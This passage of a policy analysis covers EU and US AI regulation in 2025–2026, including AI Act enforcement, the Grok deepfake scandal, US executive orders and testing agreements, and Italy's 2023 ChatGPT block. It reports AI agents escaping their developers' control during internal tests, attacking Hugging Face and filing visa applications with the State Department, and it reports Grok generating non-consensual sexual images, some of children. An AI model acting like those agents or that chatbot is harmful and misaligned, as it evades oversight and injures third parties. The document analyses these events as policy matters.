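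Critics think the Commission gave way to pressure. Chatham House attributes the EU's wider retreat from safety to industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and anxiety about growth. It reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Kraus notes that the Trump administration lobbied against implementing the Act, and that Sweden's prime minister asked for a pause.

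The missing standards justify some delay, but they explain its length less well. The Commission first suggested starting the duties once standards were ready, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible. The final law fixes those dates, so the duties won't start sooner even if the standards are finished a year early, but companies can plan around a known date.

If American pressure had been decisive, though, the rules for general-purpose models would probably have been the first to be delayed, because they affect American AI companies most directly. The Omnibus left their timetable unchanged. The $175 million is evidence of how much the industry wanted from Brussels, but it doesn't measure what the industry got. The delay seems to have had both a good administrative reason and a political one, the wish to be seen helping business. Separating the two would require the Commission's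 internal estimates of when the standards would be ready.

### Four months of enforcement

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could investigate and fine their providers from 2 August 2026. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained to Soares that Europe had responded to the attack with silence. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that a panel of 60 independent scientists supports the unit, as does the office's lead adviser, an Oxford computer scientist.

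The office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and thinks it now expects companies to have prepared.

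Officials' language became tougher in September. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, asked about OpenAI's agents, told providers to "get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks, and it later sent further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the subjects: how many incidents there were, whether they affected the EU, what the companies had changed, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

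On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine or a recall under these rules.

The EU may struggle to impose a penalty because the agents escaped during internal tests, and the AI Act exempts some research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the exemption reaches. Bloomberg's sources suggest that regulators could get around it by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. California's SB 53 doesn't clearly cover the Hugging Face attack either.

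Four months is too short to call the Commission weak, since a careful investigation takes longer and a hasty fine might not survive in court. But the Commission also has political reasons to wait. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The office also has only 36 evaluators, so it can't check much of what companies report. In November several research and campaign groups, joined by scientists including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to do so and to enforce the rules fully.

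### Grok and the undressed photographs

European officials can move faster when the harm is easier to see. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Musk's AI chatbot Grok to remove the clothes from photographs of real people, and it often did. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that some of the altered pictures showed children undressed, in sexual positions and sometimes being hurt. She puts the number of illegal images of children at 23,000 or more, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images. The group also estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, most of them of adults.

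Newspapers around the world covered the story in the first week of January, and governments reacted almost at once. The Commission said it was "very seriously looking" into the complaints. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January the British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X. X first limited image generation on the platform to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. By the end of the month, the Commission had opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. Ireland's data-protection regulator then opened its own inquiry.

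X had been publishing the risk assessments that this law requires. Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. So the rule that should have prevented the scandal already existed, but X assessed its own risks badly and no one stopped it. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on the same kind of self-assessment.

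Members of the European Parliament wanted a new law as well. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member who helped design the ban, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that the Commission had lacked the tools and perhaps the determination to deal with the problem, so he decided to target the technology. Parliament and the Council added the ban to the Omnibus, and Parliament approved it in June.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale or use of AI systems to make sexual images of an identifiable person without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* explains that a provider whose system could produce such images must build in adequate safeguards, such as tools that detect abuse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*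 reports that officials have asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading through their services.

### Was the ban proportionate?

Weighing burden against benefit, the ban is one of the easier AI decisions a legislature will face. Most of what it prohibits is useful only to abusers. An app built to undress strangers in photos has hardly any legitimate customers, and a general image generator can stay on the market if it has proper safeguards. The harm is severe, and victims can't protect themselves by avoiding the product.

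One reasonable objection is that "adequate" safeguards are hard to define. The Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft on the day it took effect, with comments open until January, so a small developer of image models may not know what to build. Another, from Vergnolle, is that Europe needed to enforce the law it already had. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its turnover under the Digital Services Act, but its investigation of X was still open eleven months later.

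Early evidence supports her. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still available in the EU on the ban's first day, according to research commissioned by Green members of the Parliament. The ten had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Only one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have closed. One day is little evidence about a law, but the ban will remain hard to enforce against sites run from outside Europe. It is easier to enforce against Grok, which hadn't been fully fixed either. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* cites Reuters' finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when told that they had not consented.

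The ban is therefore proportionate but may not achieve much, because passing it was quicker than finding and punishing the people who break it.

The press improved this decision, so media pressure does not always make risk decisions worse. Apps of this kind had existed for years, and people had downloaded them hundreds of millions of times before legislators banned them. The case for acting on Alar depended more on an estimate, because nobody could observe the cancer risk, whereas anyone could check that the harm from Grok was real. If the true number of images of children were 2,300 and not 23,000, the case for acting would be nearly as strong. Media attention seems to help when it exposes an existing harm that officials have neglected, and to mislead when it makes a small or unknown probability feel large.

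Public attention still affected which harms the legislators dealt with first. The Omnibus introduced the ban within six months of the Parliament's vote and postponed the duties on hiring systems by sixteen months. Unfair hiring systems may also harm many people, but newspapers have a harder time covering that harm because there is no picture to print and wrongly rejected applicants seldom find out why they were rejected.

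## United States federal policy on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Most of the companies questioned by the EU's AI Office are American, and the US government could regulate them more directly than the EU can. But Congress has never passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Federal policy since 2023 has consisted mainly of presidential orders and agreements with developers, which a president can cancel quickly. The policy has changed sometimes because of new evidence about the technology, and sometimes because of a new office-holder or pressure from people with a stake in it.

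### An order and its revocation

President Biden signed his main order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make companies report safety tests of their largest models. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold California later adopted. The Commerce Department also set up the US AI Safety Institute, which could test models only with the companies' agreement.

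President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The revocation followed a change of president, not new evidence that frontier models were safer than Biden had thought. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, so voters had some chance to approve it, but it fails the test of correction, which requires new evidence. The repeal is also hard to defend as relief from a heavy burden, because few companies could afford to cross the threshold and those that did mostly had to share results they already had.

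The institute continued after the order was revoked, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, notes that the new name dropped the word "safety" and that the first director had left soon after the inauguration. The institute's work changed less than its name, and by May 2026 CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. But developers no longer had to tell the government about their own tests.

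### Trying to stop the states

Some Republicans also wanted to stop states from regulating AI where the federal government had not. They put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California passed SB 53 that September. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld part of a federal broadband fund from states with "onerous" AI laws.

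An executive order can't override a state law. Only Congress can, or a court that finds the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The December order therefore relied on the threat of lawsuits and lost federal funding, which a governor would have to weigh before signing an AI bill.

There is a sensible case for a single national rule, because a developer usually releases the same model in every state and filling in fifty different incident forms wouldn't make it safer. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of that, about $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that CCIA, an interested party, assumes would come from faster adoption of AI.

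The bigger problem was that no federal rule existed to replace the state ones. The White House did not ask Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" until March 2026. Between the Senate's vote and the December order, no evidence had emerged that state AI laws were doing serious damage. But the states had started to regulate frontier developers, who had sympathetic advisers in the White House, notably the venture capitalist David Sacks.

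### What Mythos Preview changed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview and limited its release because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reports that the announcement alarmed officials in Washington. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains the worry in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Only a few companies could use such models then, but other developers would soon build similar ones, and some would not restrict them. So banks and hospitals had limited time to repair their software before criminals had the same tools.

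On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was considering a process under which developers would release future models "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Such a process would go further than any of Biden's AI policies.

Incentives alone do not easily explain this. The administration had promised light regulation, and investors had shaped its AI policy, yet about a month of new evidence led it to consider something close to licensing. Much of that evidence came from Anthropic, which benefits if people think its models are powerful. But withholding a product from most of its potential customers is an expensive way to advertise it. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, so it had little reason to take the company's word.

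CAISI, the obvious body to check such claims, was in some disorder. In April, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became its director, and the White House forced him out within days. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had told them about the appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, was an Energy Department official in Trump's first term.

On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to reflect Trump's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Developers may give the testers versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026).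 This concession is valuable because a tester who sees only the public version may learn that it refuses to write an attack without learning whether it could.

Six days later the announcement had disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the Commerce Department's link led to an error page and later to CAISI's home page. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the White House had ordered the removal while it finished an executive order.

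### Ninety days become thirty

The White House planned to sign that order on 21 May and had invited leading AI executives to the ceremony, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The draft would have let the government study a new model for up to 90 days before its release, if the developer agreed. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He said he was worried about American companies' competition with China.

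No reassuring news about Mythos had arrived that week. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that the cancellation came after Sacks got involved, although Trump wasn't keen on the draft either. Sacks had already left his White House post but still advised the president. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some people in the industry had wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) refers readers to an analysis of the order titled "AI Governance by Phone Call".

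Trump signed Executive Order 14409 twelve days later, on 2 June. The main change was a shorter period, 30 days instead of 90. The order also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. Axios' source credits Sacks with shortening the period and with keeping the arrangement voluntary when some officials wanted to make it compulsory.

Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as critical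 infrastructure operators that need to fix their software early. The order states that none of this authorises compulsory licensing.

Thirty days is a maximum and taking part is optional, so a developer can give the government no time at all without breaking a rule. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that was good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

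Whether 30 days is long enough depends on the size of the possible loss. In the earlier example, a month of testing cost £50 million and removed £100 million of expected harm, because it had an even chance of finding the flaw. If each further month has an even chance of finding a flaw that testers have missed so far, the second removes £50 million and the third £25 million. The first month is then worth its cost, the second breaks even, and the third costs more than it saves. But if the flaw could do five times as much damage, the third month removes £125 million and all three are worthwhile. Trump's 30 days may be reasonable, but neither he nor Sacks is known to have based the number on such an estimate, and the reason Trump gave was competition.

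The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The order also lacks public criteria for trusted partners, although early access to a powerful model is valuable to a company. The Federation suggests that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, should assess the tests, and that a civilian agency should publish the criteria.

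### CAISI goes quiet

About a week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The story, which also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross, but the story includes no denial from her.

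AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, published later, in November, supports this account. It found that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. Fall had resigned after a few months, leaving the head of the centre's parent institute as acting director. The restriction applied only to publication. In June CAISI was still evaluating models and sharing its work with other agencies.

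Disagreement among officials partly explains this. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security agencies to have more say over testing, and the June order gave the agencies that say. Some of their colleagues complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI supported CAISI and asked for it to have more money and responsibilities.

OpenAI's request for a stronger examiner may have been both self-interested and good for the public, though a simple theory of regulatory capture wouldn't predict it. OpenAI had worked with CAISI for almost two years, whereas security officials might hold up a release for reasons the company couldn't see.

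CAISI's silence matters most for the evidence test, because a civilian agency can publish its methods and let other researchers find mistakes. It was a small counterweight to the security agencies anyway, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In the autumn, officials asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told AP. Some people hoped being closer to the president would bring it more money, and others feared the White House would soften its findings to please the industry.

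### A secret framework and a public failure

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the tests and the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said the framework was final but didn't publish it or say how it would measure models or when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to hand over key documents after that.

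Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the test questions could prepare its model for them, and a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. But neither reason explains why the government wouldn't give a starting date.

The framework was also poorly suited to the summer's main AI emergency. It lets the government examine a model shortly before release, but OpenAI's agents were still in internal testing when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's agents were also being tested when they sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, according to New York Times findings recounted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

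Members of Congress have proposed several bills about AI agents. Some would let victims of hacking by these agents sue the developers, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). CNN (2026) reports that Trump, by contrast, had called fears about AI a "hoax", and that he put outpacing China and keeping the economic gains from AI ahead of the public's concerns.

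### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September 2026, Trump was under pressure to respond to concerns about AI. Companies had disclosed more incidents, an Anthropic engineer had resigned with a public warning about AI, and the midterm elections were weeks away. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, keep them from hacking, and have an internal team check that the controls work. They also agreed to outside audits and board oversight.

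Trump called these promises "morally binding", which means no court will enforce them. By November the administration hadn't said how it would check whether the companies kept them.

Crowell & Moring observes that the White House seemed to be moving in the opposite direction from its June order, relying more on the companies as worries about their models grew. That is partly right, but the accord didn't repeal the order, and it covers biological threats, chemical threats and failures during training, which the order left out. The accord may also gain some legal force indirectly. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), Arnold & Porter notes that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. Under a negligence rule like the one Shavell analysed, a developer that skipped a precaution its rivals had promised to take would then be easier to sue.

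On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order puts no duties on companies, but it includes a request for a proposed legal definition of the new term, which could matter if Congress adopted it.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists as members the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay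 Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Bessent. Kupor was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that opposed SB 1047. His background doesn't disqualify him, since the government needs people who understand the industry, but it makes him an odd choice for anyone who wants the force to keep its distance from the industry.

### The argument for staying first

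Clayton argues that the risks increase if America isn't first. For example, if American developers are six months ahead of their rivals, banks and utilities have six months to find and repair flaws with the best available model before a hostile state can use a similar one to hack them. A 90-day government review that kept the model from those defenders would use up half the lead, and a 30-day review would use up a sixth. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) also links American leadership to the protection of critical infrastructure.

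The argument is much weaker for a model that escapes its developer's control. An American company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and an American lead did not prevent it. Hurrying may make such accidents more likely. Chinese officials could also use Clayton's reasoning, which is how the race that Dafoe described starts.

Clayton's position is stricter than Trump's talk of self-policing. In a television interview on 17 October, he said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. He gave Anthropic's visa applications as a reason to consider compulsory incident reporting. If the Force recommends it, the administration will have departed considerably from the accord within a few months.

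Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told AP that Clayton's appointment shows a push to treat model safety as a national security matter, to be handled in secret and at the president's discretion. He thinks this approach overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The secrecy also weakens the White House's claim to a public mandate, because voters can hardly judge decisions that officials won't explain.

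### Advanced chips for China

If staying ahead of China is the main safety policy, the government should be reluctant to sell China the chips that train frontier models. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best products but still powerful. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with Trump.

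By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues report that Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and that the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had been shipped to China by that date, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s there. The policy may therefore have done little harm so far, but officials couldn't have known that when they approved the sales.

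Supporters of the sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers and revenue. That could be right over ten years. But their argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that delaying an American model's release by 60 days would endanger the country's lead, since the chips could shorten that lead too. Each policy gave a large American company something it wanted. The government also stood to gain from the sales, because Trump had said it would take 25% of them.

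Huang resigned on 12 November during a scandal that included reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back, and he had his job back eleven days after resigning. Five Democratic senators said Americans "deserve to know why the president intervened in this extraordinary manner". A company would not normally get such treatment merely for having good arguments, though none of this proves that Huang's access decided the H200 policy.

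Commerce tightened the rules again on 16 November, when it moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries. A week later it restricted trade with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of helping to supply China. Megaspeed was already under investigation in 2025, so the restriction seems to reflect a change in pressure more than new evidence.

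### What voters were angry about

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring reports that 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, voters appear to have given legislators a mandate to address AI policy.

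The poll is not a guide to policy, because it combined AI and data centres in one question, and the two can worry people for quite different reasons. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and water, and their neighbours may fear higher bills. If 45% of voters cared mainly about data centres and 11% about dangerous models, the poll would show 56%, as it would if those figures were reversed. A voter who liked AI and wanted more data centres could also have given the same answer.

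Other evidence points to data centres. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them, and CNN reported in October that anger about them was disrupting congressional races. Voters can see data centres and their own electricity bills, so they can easily reward or punish politicians over them, as with the disaster relief that Healy and Malhotra studied. A catastrophic AI accident hasn't happened, and people who fear one can't vote on it in a local ballot measure. But escaped agents had been in the news since July, and some candidates combined the issues. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against a local data centre and also called for a pause in AI development.

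Electricity and other local costs were probably the larger concern, though nobody can tell from this poll. A pollster could find out by asking about data centres and dangerous models separately, or by checking whether voters far from any planned data centre cared as much as those near one.

Six days after the election, the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. This protection is a reasonable response to voters, but it does nothing about frontier models. Anger over electricity bills could win more votes for AI safety legislation, or it could let politicians claim to have dealt with AI when they have dealt only with electricity.

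The industry had spent heavily to prevent strict rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start in 2025 with over $100 million, supports candidates in both parties who favour light national regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. Counting winners wouldn't show what this money achieved, since funds often back candidates who would have won anyway. But preemption, one of the industry's main goals, became less likely, and Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House.

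### The FRONTIER Act after the election

The main bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, began as a compromise. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it in July. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report incidents, assess risks and undergo independent audits. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer used it only internally. That power would have covered agents like those that attacked Hugging Face if the Secretary had learned about them in time and judged the danger catastrophic.

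In exchange, the original bill would have stopped states from adding new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. This would have prevented California from adopting most of the testing and reporting rules that Newsom's experts proposed in November. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would instead set a federal minimum and let states demand more. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new ones with little human involvement.

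Between July and November, Trahan's party won the House, so she needed fewer concessions to get a bill through it. The science hadn't changed in that time. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

She will still need Republicans if Trump vetoes the bill. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. A floor that leaves California free to regulate is the part of the bill most likely to lose those Republican votes. The Force's report on risks and opportunities is due around 1 February 2027, about a month after the new Congress meets. Mandatory incident reporting seems the part most likely to become law, because Clayton is already considering it and Obernolte backed it in July.

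## Two orders that took a model offline

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a dangerous model. In June 2026 the Secretary, Howard Lutnick, got two models taken off the market without such a law by requiring an export licence for them. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority had used a privacy law to get ChatGPT taken offline in the country for four weeks. Both authorities acted within days of learning about a problem and let the products return within a month.

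### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The Garante, Italy's independent data-protection authority, opened an inquiry after reading about it in the press, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March the authority's president signed an urgent order against OpenAI. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records that the board ratified the order on 8 April.

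The Garante objected to much more than the leak. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires a company that uses personal data to tell people what it is doing and to have a legal basis, such as their consent. According to the Italian news agency AGI (2023), the Garante found that OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected. The Garante also found no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train the model. It objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people, according to VelvetMag (2023), and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial Intelligence, Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ChatGPT* (2023).

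Only the leak was new. The other problems, if they were violations, dated from ChatGPT's release four months earlier. The press reports therefore seem to explain the timing of the Garante's action better than its objections. Austria, France and Spain apply the same law but did not block ChatGPT.

Italy's Garante told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy and gave it 20 days to reply. This order didn't formally ban the chatbot either, but a chatbot can hardly answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked Italian users itself, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

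On 11 April the Garante listed the changes OpenAI had to make and set a deadline of 30 April (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*). OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and offered Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. ChatGPT was available again by 28 April.

OpenAI did not have to retrain the model, and language models still make false statements about people. The Garante mostly got better notices and forms. These have some value, and the new form was open to people across the EU, though only Italians had lost the service. But the Garante might have got the same changes by setting the April deadline in March and leaving ChatGPT online. The best counterargument is that OpenAI had little presence in Europe at the time, and losing a whole country gave it a strong reason to answer quickly.

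### What four weeks without ChatGPT cost

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to study how the block affected programmers. They compared the change in Italian users' activity after the block with the change among users in other countries. This comparison removes influences that affect every country equally, such as the approach of Easter.

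Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, while ChatGPT was still offline. They examined more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a piece of software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the 2.4% average, for two business days. But software releases are rare, and they found no significant change in total activity or in two broader measures of output. They also found no effect on programmers who listed no organisation.

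A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It followed 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered the four working days before the block and the four after the following weekend. Across all users, the block had no significant effect on whether a person produced any work on a given day. Italians did close fewer issues (reported bugs and similar tasks), with the daily chance of closing one falling by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%.

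Less experienced programmers (those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later) seem to have done better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to code whose faults they couldn't recognise, though they accept that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

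The first paper alone would have left readers thinking that a short block had halved programmers' output. The second is more reliable, but it covers only a few days and uses the year someone joined GitHub as a crude measure of skill. Its overall result also depends on the statistical model. When the researchers leave out separate time trends for Italy and the comparison countries, they find a small but statistically significant increase in output. Programmers could still use GitHub's own AI assistant, so neither paper measures the effect of a government blocking every such tool.

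Many Italians looked for ways around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make an Italian user appear to be in another country. The researchers used data from other EU countries to estimate how much Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. On the first working day, Italian searches were 52 points above that estimate on Google's 100-point scale, and they averaged about 21 points above it over the week. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-detect entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%, while ordinary Tor connections hardly changed. The researchers had no daily figures for VPN use, so they can't say how many of the people who searched got back into ChatGPT.

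Research on financial markets points to larger costs. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian firms more exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed firms by around 9% during the block. A few weeks without one chatbot can't easily explain a gap that large. Investors may have feared longer restrictions, or something else may have affected the same firms.

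In a later paper from the group, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured a more direct effect by comparing Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italians issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened, which makes trading more expensive.

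Jeremy Bertomeu, who led both studies, complained in WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) that the Garante had acted without consulting "affected parties or elected officials". The objection about elected officials is odd, because a regulator that needed politicians' approval would not be independent of them. He has a stronger case about affected parties, since the Garante could have asked Italian businesses what a block would cost them, or at least published an estimate. The benefits and costs were probably both modest, but nobody has measured what Italians gained in privacy, so it's impossible to say whether the benefits were greater.

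### The €15 million fine

The Garante continued its case long after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It accused OpenAI of failing to report the leak, training its models before identifying a legal basis, not informing people properly and not checking ages. It also accused the company of not running a publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

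OpenAI appealed to a court in Rome, which suspended the fine in March 2025 on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later the court annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

The judge decided the case on the question of which country's regulator was responsible. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in an EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The Garante sent the Irish regulator the violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished. The judge held that this distinction had no basis in law, and that the Garante should have transferred the whole case because it had not yet made a final decision in February 2024. Other national authorities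 had already sent their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

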